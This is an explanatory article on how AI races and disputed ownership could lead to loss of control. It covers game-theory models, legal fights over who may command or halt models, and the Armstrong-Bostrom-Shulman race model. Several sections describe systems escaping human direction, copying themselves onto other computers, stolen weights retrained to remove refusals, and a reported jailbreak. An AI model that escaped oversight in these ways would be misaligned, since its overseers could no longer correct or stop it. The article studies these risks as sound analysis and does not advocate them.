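# Loss of control over AI through disputed ownership and competitive deployment

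## What this route to catastrophe is, and the terms needed to follow it

Loss of control over AI through disputed ownership and competitive deployment is a proposed route by which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, several developers (companies or state projects that train advanced AI systems) build powerful systems at the same time, and more than one party can claim or take the power to command a given system. These parties could include the company that built it, the company's government or staff, or a thief with a copy. The worry is that competition and disputed control make each other worse, and that developers then take less care than any of them would without rivals.

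Some of those developers now share the worry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom worsens the risks of both misuse and loss of control. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

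According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic reported this autumn that one of its models had designed improved quantum circuits with no human input between rounds, and that other models had helped develop an algorithm relevant to the mathematics behind two major encryption standards. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that AI companies may also be close to systems that train a more powerful successor on their own, which some observers expect as early as next summer.

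### What it means to lose control

Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Most published definitions are similar, but few explain what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, try to fill that gap by defining control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise under this definition, because it happens whatever anyone does.

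On this account, a person or group is in control only while four conditions hold. They must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, as a delivery driver's must fit the delivery company's.

This definition covers ownership disputes that the narrower ones miss. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, a group that cannot "come together" to choose goals has already lost control, even if every machine it owns works perfectly. An example would be a board, a ministry and a research staff who cannot agree on what their system is for. Humans can also lose control without the AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. Control is also relative, so it matters who has it and at what level. If a rival steals a developer's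 model and turns it against the developer, the developer does not control the stolen copy, though the rival may.

A definition this broad also covers incidents that nobody would call catastrophes, such as the paper's example of an airline chatbot that hands out discounts against company policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) offers a usable scale of severity, on which a catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, while an existential risk permanently ends humanity or its prospects. Grey and Segerie class race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes other dangers more likely and worse. That seems right, because a race harms nobody until something else goes wrong, and anyone who argues for this route to catastrophe has to specify what that is.

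### Three ways it could end

In one outcome, no human directs the system. It pursues goals that nobody chose, or it acts so far beyond its overseers' understanding that their instructions no longer control it. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in a November memo that this could happen even with perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that has the goals its makers intended. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the memo alongside similar appeals from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

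In another ending, the system obeys one reckless or hostile actor, and everyone else has lost the means to object. Technical work that makes AI more obedient helps against the first ending but does little against this one, because such an actor needs an obedient system.

Rivals may also fight over AI. Each may control its own copy quite well, but war or sabotage between them causes the damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons for and against expecting such a conflict. A state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status is already a source of tension. On the other hand, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and it is hard to picture China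 or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing.

The same paper lists three dangers in a race between those two countries: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of the future to AI. These are nearly the same as the endings above. The paper presents only the loss of control as new, since earlier arms races also carried the other two dangers.

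### Disputed ownership and competitive deployment

Ownership of an AI system is disputed when two or more parties claim the right, or have the means, to command, copy or stop it. Such disputes arise easily, partly because models can be copied. A model is made up of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Disputes also arise because a valuable system attracts more would-be principals, meaning people or bodies whose instructions it should follow, than it can obey at once.

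Such claims already exist in 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies and so has fuller access to their best models than the US government has. VandeHei and Allen say some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says Amodei would let regulators block training, releases and even internal use of dangerous models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's account of a race to the bottom but objects to entrusting the decision to the head of the company that is winning the race.

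Competitive deployment means putting an AI system to use earlier or more widely than one otherwise would, because rivals may do so first. It is typical in a race, a contest in which each developer gains by being ahead and can move faster by taking less care.

Disputed ownership can encourage competitive deployment, because a company that expects a thief or a ministry to end its exclusive use of its model has a reason to use it now. Competitive deployment also makes ownership disputes more likely, because early and wide deployment puts the system within reach of more people who might copy it, and a visible lead makes the system worth taking. Even a lead held with good intentions has this effect. Amodei wants Anthropic in front so that it can pull other companies towards safer practices, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing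 the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy also induces others to race to superintelligence, which is not worthwhile if the safer practices are still inadequate.

Whether this feedback occurs depends on what the disputing parties claim. A second party with the power to use a system adds pressure to hurry, but one with the power to stop it, such as a regulator or a group of staff who refuse to work on it, can slow things down.

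### An invented case

Suppose that in January a developer called Alder finishes training a model that does most AI research better than Alder's own staff. A competitor, Birch, will have an equally capable model in April. The companies and events are invented, but the waiting periods mentioned below are real proposals.

Alder's safety team asks for five months of testing. The directors can agree and lose the lead, or cut the testing to two months and keep part of the lead. The outcome is easiest to change at this stage because nobody outside Alder has to consent. But Alder alone bears the loss from waiting, unless Birch promises to wait too and Alder can check that it does.

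**Building the successor.** Alder's researchers want to use the model to build its successor before the tests end. A compulsory pause would help here. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, Business Standard reports, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. A 14-day wait would use up about a sixth of Alder's three-month lead, and a 90-day wait would use up all of it. Alder might choose to wait 14 days, but it would be unlikely to wait 90 unless the law also bound Birch, which would keep the gap between them roughly the same.

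In February the government learns that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks, and demands it for its own use with some safeguards off. Alder's board refuses, while part of the staff wants the model shut down. If the law already settles who may command such a system and who may halt it, that can end the dispute. Without such a law, the board has an incentive to sell access to thousands of firms before an order arrives, because a product the economy depends on is harder to take away.

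In March a foreign laboratory steals a copy of the weights of Alder's model. Alder could have prevented this by paying for better security a year earlier. Now Alder and its government can either disclose the theft and seek a halt on all sides, or conclude that their lead is gone and speed up. The foreign laboratory has the model but not the people who know its faults.

**Handing over decisions.** By summer Alder, Birch and the foreign laboratory all run systems of similar power. Human review slows each of them down, so each is tempted to let its copies act with less review. All three can still insist that a person be able to stop the copies, and regularly test that the stop works. After this point humans may have no decisions left to make.

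All three endings are still possible in the last stage. If the copies pursue something nobody intended and monitoring has become too limited to catch it, no human directs the system. If one laboratory removes the remaining safeguards and pulls ahead, its director gains control over everyone else's future. If the home government attacks a foreign data centre to destroy the stolen copy, the rivals are at war. Any of the five failures might be avoided, so the full sequence is less likely than any one of them. But the failures are not independent, since a theft in March makes it much harder to justify patient human review in July.

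### Shared risk, private risk and equilibrium

Formal models reduce stories like this one to a few numbers and distinguish private risks from shared ones. A private risk is a setback that harms only the actor who cut corners, such as a failed product or a lawsuit. A shared risk is a disaster that harms all rivals, whichever of them caused it. Being careful protects Alder from private risks but not from shared ones, because Birch's carelessness is enough to ruin both. Amodei bases his case for binding law on shared risk, arguing that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

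An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, introduces the idea with nuclear arming. A side loses 1 by building weapons, and takes 2 from the other side if it alone builds them. If the two sides are Alder and Birch, the payoffs are as follows, with Alder's first.

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
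|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Alder races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Alder does better by racing whether Birch holds back (1 rather than 0) or races (−1 rather than −2). The same is true for Birch, so both race and end at −1, although each would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is the bottom right cell.

According to the essay, a large enough shared risk changes the game. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, and a disaster −9 to both sides, and any AI built in a hurry has a 20 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint, so neither side wants to race first. But if Birch is already racing, Alder does better by joining in. With an even chance of winning if there is no disaster, Alder's expected payoff is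 −1.8, against −2.6 for standing aside. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and game theorists call it a stag hunt. With these payoffs, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint when the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent.

The game that the real developers are playing depends on what they believe about that chance, and their beliefs may differ. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, presents a related model in which two countries each choose a "baseline" or an "accelerated" programme. In this model, both countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

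Both models leave out disputed ownership. In the essay, the first superintelligence prevails over any later one. In RAND's basic game, exactly one country develops the technology, and countries guide their firms' choices. Neither table includes the ministry that quarrels with Alder or the laboratory that copies its weights, which is a reason for caution in applying such results to the whole chain.

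### Where the idea comes from

The analogy with arms races came first. According to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s. In it, two captured partners in crime must each decide whether to betray the other. Thomas Schelling, Robert Jervis and others then used this kind of reasoning to explain how states build up arms and end up in positions that none of them wanted. Jervis's version is the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to its neighbour, which responds with similar measures of its own.

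The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the concern to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain enough power to dominate the world, and that the system might also escape its makers' control. Power on that scale could make large gambles look reasonable. With Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, he also wrote the first formal model of an AI race, in which teams trade safety for speed. It circulated in 2013 and was published in a journal in 2016. Abraham and colleagues call the model foundational but note that it omits the incentives behind the teams' investment decisions. Later work has tried to add these incentives. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) extends the race game to cumulative shared risks that could create conditions for cooperation.

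There is dispute over how well the analogy fits the present. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear competition, and they cite research that traces the story of a two-power race almost entirely to American sources. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely believed.

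## Who can command, copy or stop an AI system

A developer rarely has sole control of its AI system. It may own the model, but another firm may own the computers the model runs on, contracts may limit how it is used, and a government may be able to halt its sale. When these parties disagree, the outcome depends largely on what each can do without the others' help.

### Seven layers of control

Control over an AI system has at least seven layers. The table shows what the holder of each can do alone.

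| Layer | Command the system | Copy it | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Can license others to use it | Can permit copies | Can sue unlicensed users |
| Board authority | Can order the company to use or release it | Can order staff to copy it | Can order staff to shut down the company's copies |
| Custody of the weights | Can run it, given enough computers | Can copy it at once | Can delete only the copies in hand |
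| The computers | Cannot, without the weights | Can, if the host is able to read the weights | Can switch off its own machines |
| Contract terms | A customer can use it within the terms | Cannot | A supplier can end access |
| State power | Can sometimes compel supply | Can sometimes seize a copy | Can ban or restrict it at home |
| The staff | Those with access can run it | Those with access can copy it | Can refuse to work on it |

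Legal title and board authority depend heavily on other people, even though they look like the strongest claims to control over an AI system. A court can award damages against someone who steals the weights without getting the weights back, and a board that orders a shutdown needs someone to carry it out.

Custody of a model's weights matters more than its legal status suggests, because one person with access can permanently change the balance of power by copying them. Nobody can reliably recall the copy, and its new holder can retrain the model to remove the refusals the developer built in.

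Whoever runs the computers an AI system uses can stop it more quickly, but only on those computers. The operator may also be a competitor of the system's developer. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity to SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI.

A developer can limit how customers use its model by writing restrictions into the contract and cutting off anyone who breaks them, or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. Some customers worry more about trained refusals because these take effect without the developer making a decision at the time.

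Resigning doesn't switch an AI system off, so staff can influence it only slowly. But they know how to find a model's faults and train its successor, and they can take that knowledge to a rival. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that xAI has accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets about xAI's data centres by hiring xAI's staff, although a court has dismissed the case twice.

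Many parties can therefore stop the copies they control, but perhaps nobody can stop all of them. If any one holder of the weights can release a dangerous model, the holder who most underestimates the danger effectively decides whether it is released, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### Joint ownership

Rivals could avoid some of these disputes by building one system together, but they would have to agree on what it should do for each of them. Critch and Russell (2017) study this problem in *Servant of Many Masters*, for parties who disagree about facts as well as goals.

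An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers Pareto-optimal agreements between principals who share the same beliefs. An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no change would benefit one principal without making another worse off. Under such an agreement, the system gives each principal's goals a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights can fail when the principals' beliefs differ.

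In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. A robot that gives their values equal weight splits the cake, so each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. But no robot with fixed weights would choose it, because the colour does not affect the weighted total of their values.

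In the general result, the weights move as events unfold. After a series of observations, principal *i*'s weight is proportional to

*w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(observations),

where *w*ᵢ is the starting weight and *P*ᵢ is the probability that this principal's original beliefs gave to those observations, taking the system's own actions as given. The system also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that principal.

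Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented companies from the previous section, own a system equally. Alder gives an event an 80 per cent chance, Birch gives it 20 per cent, and the event occurs. Alder's weight is now proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Birch's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the system favours Alder's goals by 4 to 1. If they gave the same chances to a second event and it also occurred, the ratio would become 16 to 1.

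Both companies could still have signed willingly, because each expected to hold most of the weight. Before the first event, Alder believes it has a 0.8 probability of holding 80 per cent of the weight and a 0.2 probability of holding 20 per cent, which averages 68 per cent. Birch holds the opposite beliefs and also expects 68 per cent for itself.

The owners of a joint AI project might well disagree about how dangerous the system is. Suppose a cautious owner puts the chance of a serious incident at 10 per cent in any month, and a confident owner puts it at 1 per cent. If they start with equal weights, a year without an incident leaves the confident owner with about three times the cautious owner's weight. An incident would multiply the ratio by ten in the cautious owner's favour, but this correction comes too late if the incident is the catastrophe.

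Equal shares in the contract therefore don't guarantee equal command later. Critch and Russell add that principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets. A principal with a fifth of the weight, or a seventeenth, has a reason to sue, switch off its computers or leave with a copy of the system. It might also try to manipulate what the system observes. The theorem doesn't cover these actions. It also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs when they create the system. Critch and Russell leave the case where principals keep some active control to future work.

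Still, the result answers one objection to joint ownership, that rivals disagree too much about the facts to share a system. Disagreement can make the bargain more attractive, since each side expects to win. Critch and Russell hoped that better terms for sharing would make nations less likely to race to build separate systems. But the theorem provides no way to hold the loser to the bargain. The owners would need to enforce it through some arrangement outside the system's goals, such as dividing custody of the weights so that neither side could copy or run them alone.

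### OpenAI's founders, board and staff

OpenAI's founders disagreed about who should control the organisation long before it had a valuable product. Elon Musk helped found it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In early 2018 he proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging the laboratory into Tesla, his car company. International Business Times reports that his co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused, and that Musk left the board that year. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and said the nonprofit would govern it.

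The nonprofit's board used its authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Former directors testified about the decision at a trial this year, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

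This is good evidence that a board may be unable to overrule a leading developer's staff when another company is ready to hire them. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could halt a dangerous model, because the directors never publicly tied the dismissal to a danger from a particular system. Employees, who stood to lose money if the company collapsed, might have reacted differently to a specific warning.

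The trial arose from a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the company's 2025 restructuring. That restructuring had turned OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit.

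OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain only a nonprofit, that a nonprofit board still ran it, and that Musk himself had sought control of the for-profit entity. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports testimony from two law professors who saw no problem with the for-profit entity OpenAI had formed with Microsoft.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that Musk intended to appeal. The dismissal left OpenAI's structure in place, and the court did not decide whether a donor can hold an AI developer to its founding purpose.

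Musk was also a competitor by then, having founded xAI in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt at sabotage, while Musk said he was defending charitable giving. In either case, a rival with no access to OpenAI's code asked a court for orders that could have removed the company's leaders and changed its ownership.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was about contract terms. The department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and six months later it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's own court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on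 supply chain label*.

The talks broke down on 27 February 2026. During the dispute, the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president order companies to put national defence work first. It is unclear whether that law could force a developer to retrain a model to remove its refusals. The government then declared the same product a danger and excluded it, which seems inconsistent with the threat.

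President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He said no military contractor could do any business with it. Amodei replied that the designation covered only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business*). Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and Microsoft continued to offer Claude to its other customers.

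The department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a product. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic's good-faith enforcement of its contract did not pose this kind of risk. She also found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by punishing it for criticism. Her opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the government's supporting record as "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

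The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already refused in April to suspend this designation while the case continued. MeriTalk quotes the court as reasoning that a limited financial risk to one company weighed less than judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

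The D.C. Circuit majority treated training as a form of manipulation because Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic's motive did not matter under this reading. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

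The government cited specific incidents as evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and an occasion when Anthropic said a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this statute also required malicious intent.

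Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it on department work. The rest of the federal government is free to buy it under the September ruling. Steptoe notes that as late as October the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

Under the majority's reasoning, a secretary who judged the risk serious enough could exclude other leading developers on the same grounds as Anthropic, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question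 of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open in November (docket summary by Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The September ruling confirms that a customer can stop using a product and make its contractors stop. Neither court gave the department command of Claude. An order to supply Claude without its limits would have transferred much more control.

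### Should a vendor be able to refuse lawful uses?

The government's best argument is that its officials answer to elected leaders, who answer to voters and courts, while a vendor's chief executive does not. On this view, Congress decides which military uses are acceptable, and a supplier should have no further say. A senior Pentagon official told Gold that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

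There is also a practical worry that a model could lead to deaths by declining a task during an operation, and officers cannot inspect it to find out when it will decline. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that courts should review national security claims and that a company may turn down government business, but objects to a vendor supplying critical systems while reserving control over their lawful uses.

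Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against the company when urging the court to refuse a rehearing.

The best argument for letting a developer limit how customers use its model is that a lawful use may still be dangerous. Legislators wrote much of the law on surveillance before any machine could read and connect the records of a whole population, so a use may be legal only because they never considered it. The developer may also see more clearly than its customer that a model is too unreliable to choose human targets.

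Automation can also remove a safeguard that depends on people. Mass surveillance once needed thousands of workers, some of whom could refuse an unlawful order or expose it. If AI does their work, the only safeguard left may be that its developer trained it to refuse such orders.

The government's argument is strongest against a vendor that can add or reinterpret limits during an operation. It is weaker against fixed limits that the department knew about when it chose the product, since the department could have bought something else. The availability of alternatives also weakens the vendor's argument. If a rival will supply a comparable model with fewer limits, Anthropic's refusal protects people only until the replacement arrives, and every vendor comes under pressure to accept terms it would otherwise reject.

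### The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June the US government showed that it could stop an Anthropic model almost at once. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and also had a restricted version, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model.

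The US government's directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers to ensure it complied. The directive was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

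The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), CNN identified the source as Amazon, which also sells access to Claude. Anthropic said that the technique it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

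The Commerce Department eased the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

Anthropic owned the model and held its weights throughout, but this did not help it keep the model on sale. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

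This shows that a government can halt a model quickly, which should partly encourage anyone who wants governments to be able to stop dangerous ones. But the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order. The rule on foreign employees may also have locked out some of the people best able to repair the flaw. Critics complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, and similar objections are likely whenever a country with rivals stops a model alone.

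### Nationalisation and public shareholders

Nationalisation would end the dispute between vendor and state by giving the government legal ownership of the system and possession of the weights and perhaps the computers. Supporters can argue that this would improve security, because a government could guard the weights as it guards nuclear secrets, while a company under commercial pressure may spend too little on protecting them. A single national project would also end the race among domestic developers, and its leaders would answer to elected politicians instead of investors.

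The main objection to a state project is that divided control is a safeguard. A president who commands the country's only advanced AI system needs no vendor's consent, and nobody outside the government has a comparable system to check its claims. Foreign rivals may also see the project as a weapons programme and speed up their own, an example of the security dilemma. A government can seize a model's weights but may not be able to keep the researchers who understand them.

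An American president probably could not nationalise an AI developer without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without congressional authority. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic's last funding round before the June shutdown valued it at $965 billion, so Congress would have to approve a very large sum to buy it at close to that price.

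The June shutdown suggests a cheaper alternative, in which officials decide who may use a model and when, while the company still owns the model and pays for it. This gives the state much of the power to stop a system without responsibility for running it. It also makes it less clear who is to blame if a model officials approved causes a disaster.

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, public shareholders also became part-owners of the company, but they cannot give its model instructions. They can vote on directors, sue those who mislead them or breach their duties, and sell their shares. How much their votes matter depends on how much voting power insiders keep.

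These powers could work against caution. A board that holds back a model for safety may face a falling share price and angry investors, and the June shutdown was costly even though it lasted less than three weeks. But investors also lose if a hurried release causes a disaster, and the duty to disclose serious risks may expose problems that a private company could hide. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which makes it harder for shareholders to win a lawsuit merely because its directors put safety before profit.

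National Law Review puts the Pentagon contract in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War at $200 million, about 0.02 per cent of the company's valuation in June. Investors could easily absorb the loss of that contract. A ban on all business with military contractors, which Hegseth initially announced, would have given them a far stronger reason to press the board to give way.

### Who would own an escaped system?

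These claims assume that someone can find the system and identify its owner. An AI system that copied itself onto other computers and kept running might have no obvious owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that existing property law can still assign it one.

If investigators can trace the system to its maker, Fagan would generally give ownership to the maker under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a thing also owns what comes from it. He would also apply accession to untraceable software on a server that only one person or firm uses. For untraceable software on a shared cloud service, he prefers a rule of first possession, under which the first person or firm to gain decrypted access and take custody becomes the owner. If capturing the system costs more than it is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

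Fagan is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that nobody owns AI agents that other agents create without human instructions. Both see a danger in leaving such agents without an owner, because people could build a useful AI system, renounce it and still use its services without paying tax.

Fagan's rules suit a dangerous AI system less well than they suit his example, an automated newsletter that keeps publishing after the record of its owners is lost. First possession gives a system to whoever captures it first, even if that is a reckless company or a hostile state. The rule also works best when there is only one thing to capture. An escaped AI system might have a thousand copies, each held by a different captor who could not recall the others.

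Assigning ownership of a traceable system to its maker works better because courts could then more easily hold the maker responsible for the damage. But it also gives makers a reason to hide their connection to the system, and Fagan himself expects some to design systems that evade attribution. Even a maker who accepted ownership might be unable to stop the copies.

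## Why developers in a race take less care

A developer whose ownership nobody disputes may still cut its safety work because of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard explanation. In its model, the race pushes every team to take less care, even though none is foolish or malicious and all know that carelessness can cause a disaster.

### How safe the leader can afford to be

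In a model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's AI runs, so the chance of disaster depends on the winner's safety level alone.

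A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the invented companies from earlier, know each other's capabilities, and that Alder leads by a gap Δ. Birch can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below Alder's. If Alder chooses *s*, Birch can win with a level just under *s* − Δ, and that is also what winning is worth to Birch. Letting Alder win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Birch therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

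(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Alder wants to be as safe as it can be and still win, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, Alder's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40 per cent. Birch's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it waits (half of 0.6) or overtakes (0.6 − 0.3). If Alder raised its safety level to 0.7, Birch could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4, and its expected payoff would be almost 0.4 instead of the 0.35 it would get by waiting. Alder can choose full safety without giving Birch a reason to overtake only if enmity is 0.3 or less.

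Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with only a brief justification. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it in their study of a pledge to give away extreme profits. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, derive it as a special case of a broader model. They also show that the second team's safety level is exactly Δ below the leader's whenever the leader is less than fully safe. Birch cuts its care just enough to catch up with Alder, and this threat stops Alder from being any safer.

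So the leader can cause the disaster even if its rival never deploys anything. Disputed ownership makes a race more dangerous partly by narrowing the gap between developers. If a thief passed enough of Alder's work to Birch to shrink the gap from 0.3 to 0.1, Alder's safety level at an enmity of 0.5 would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

### More teams, larger differences and more information

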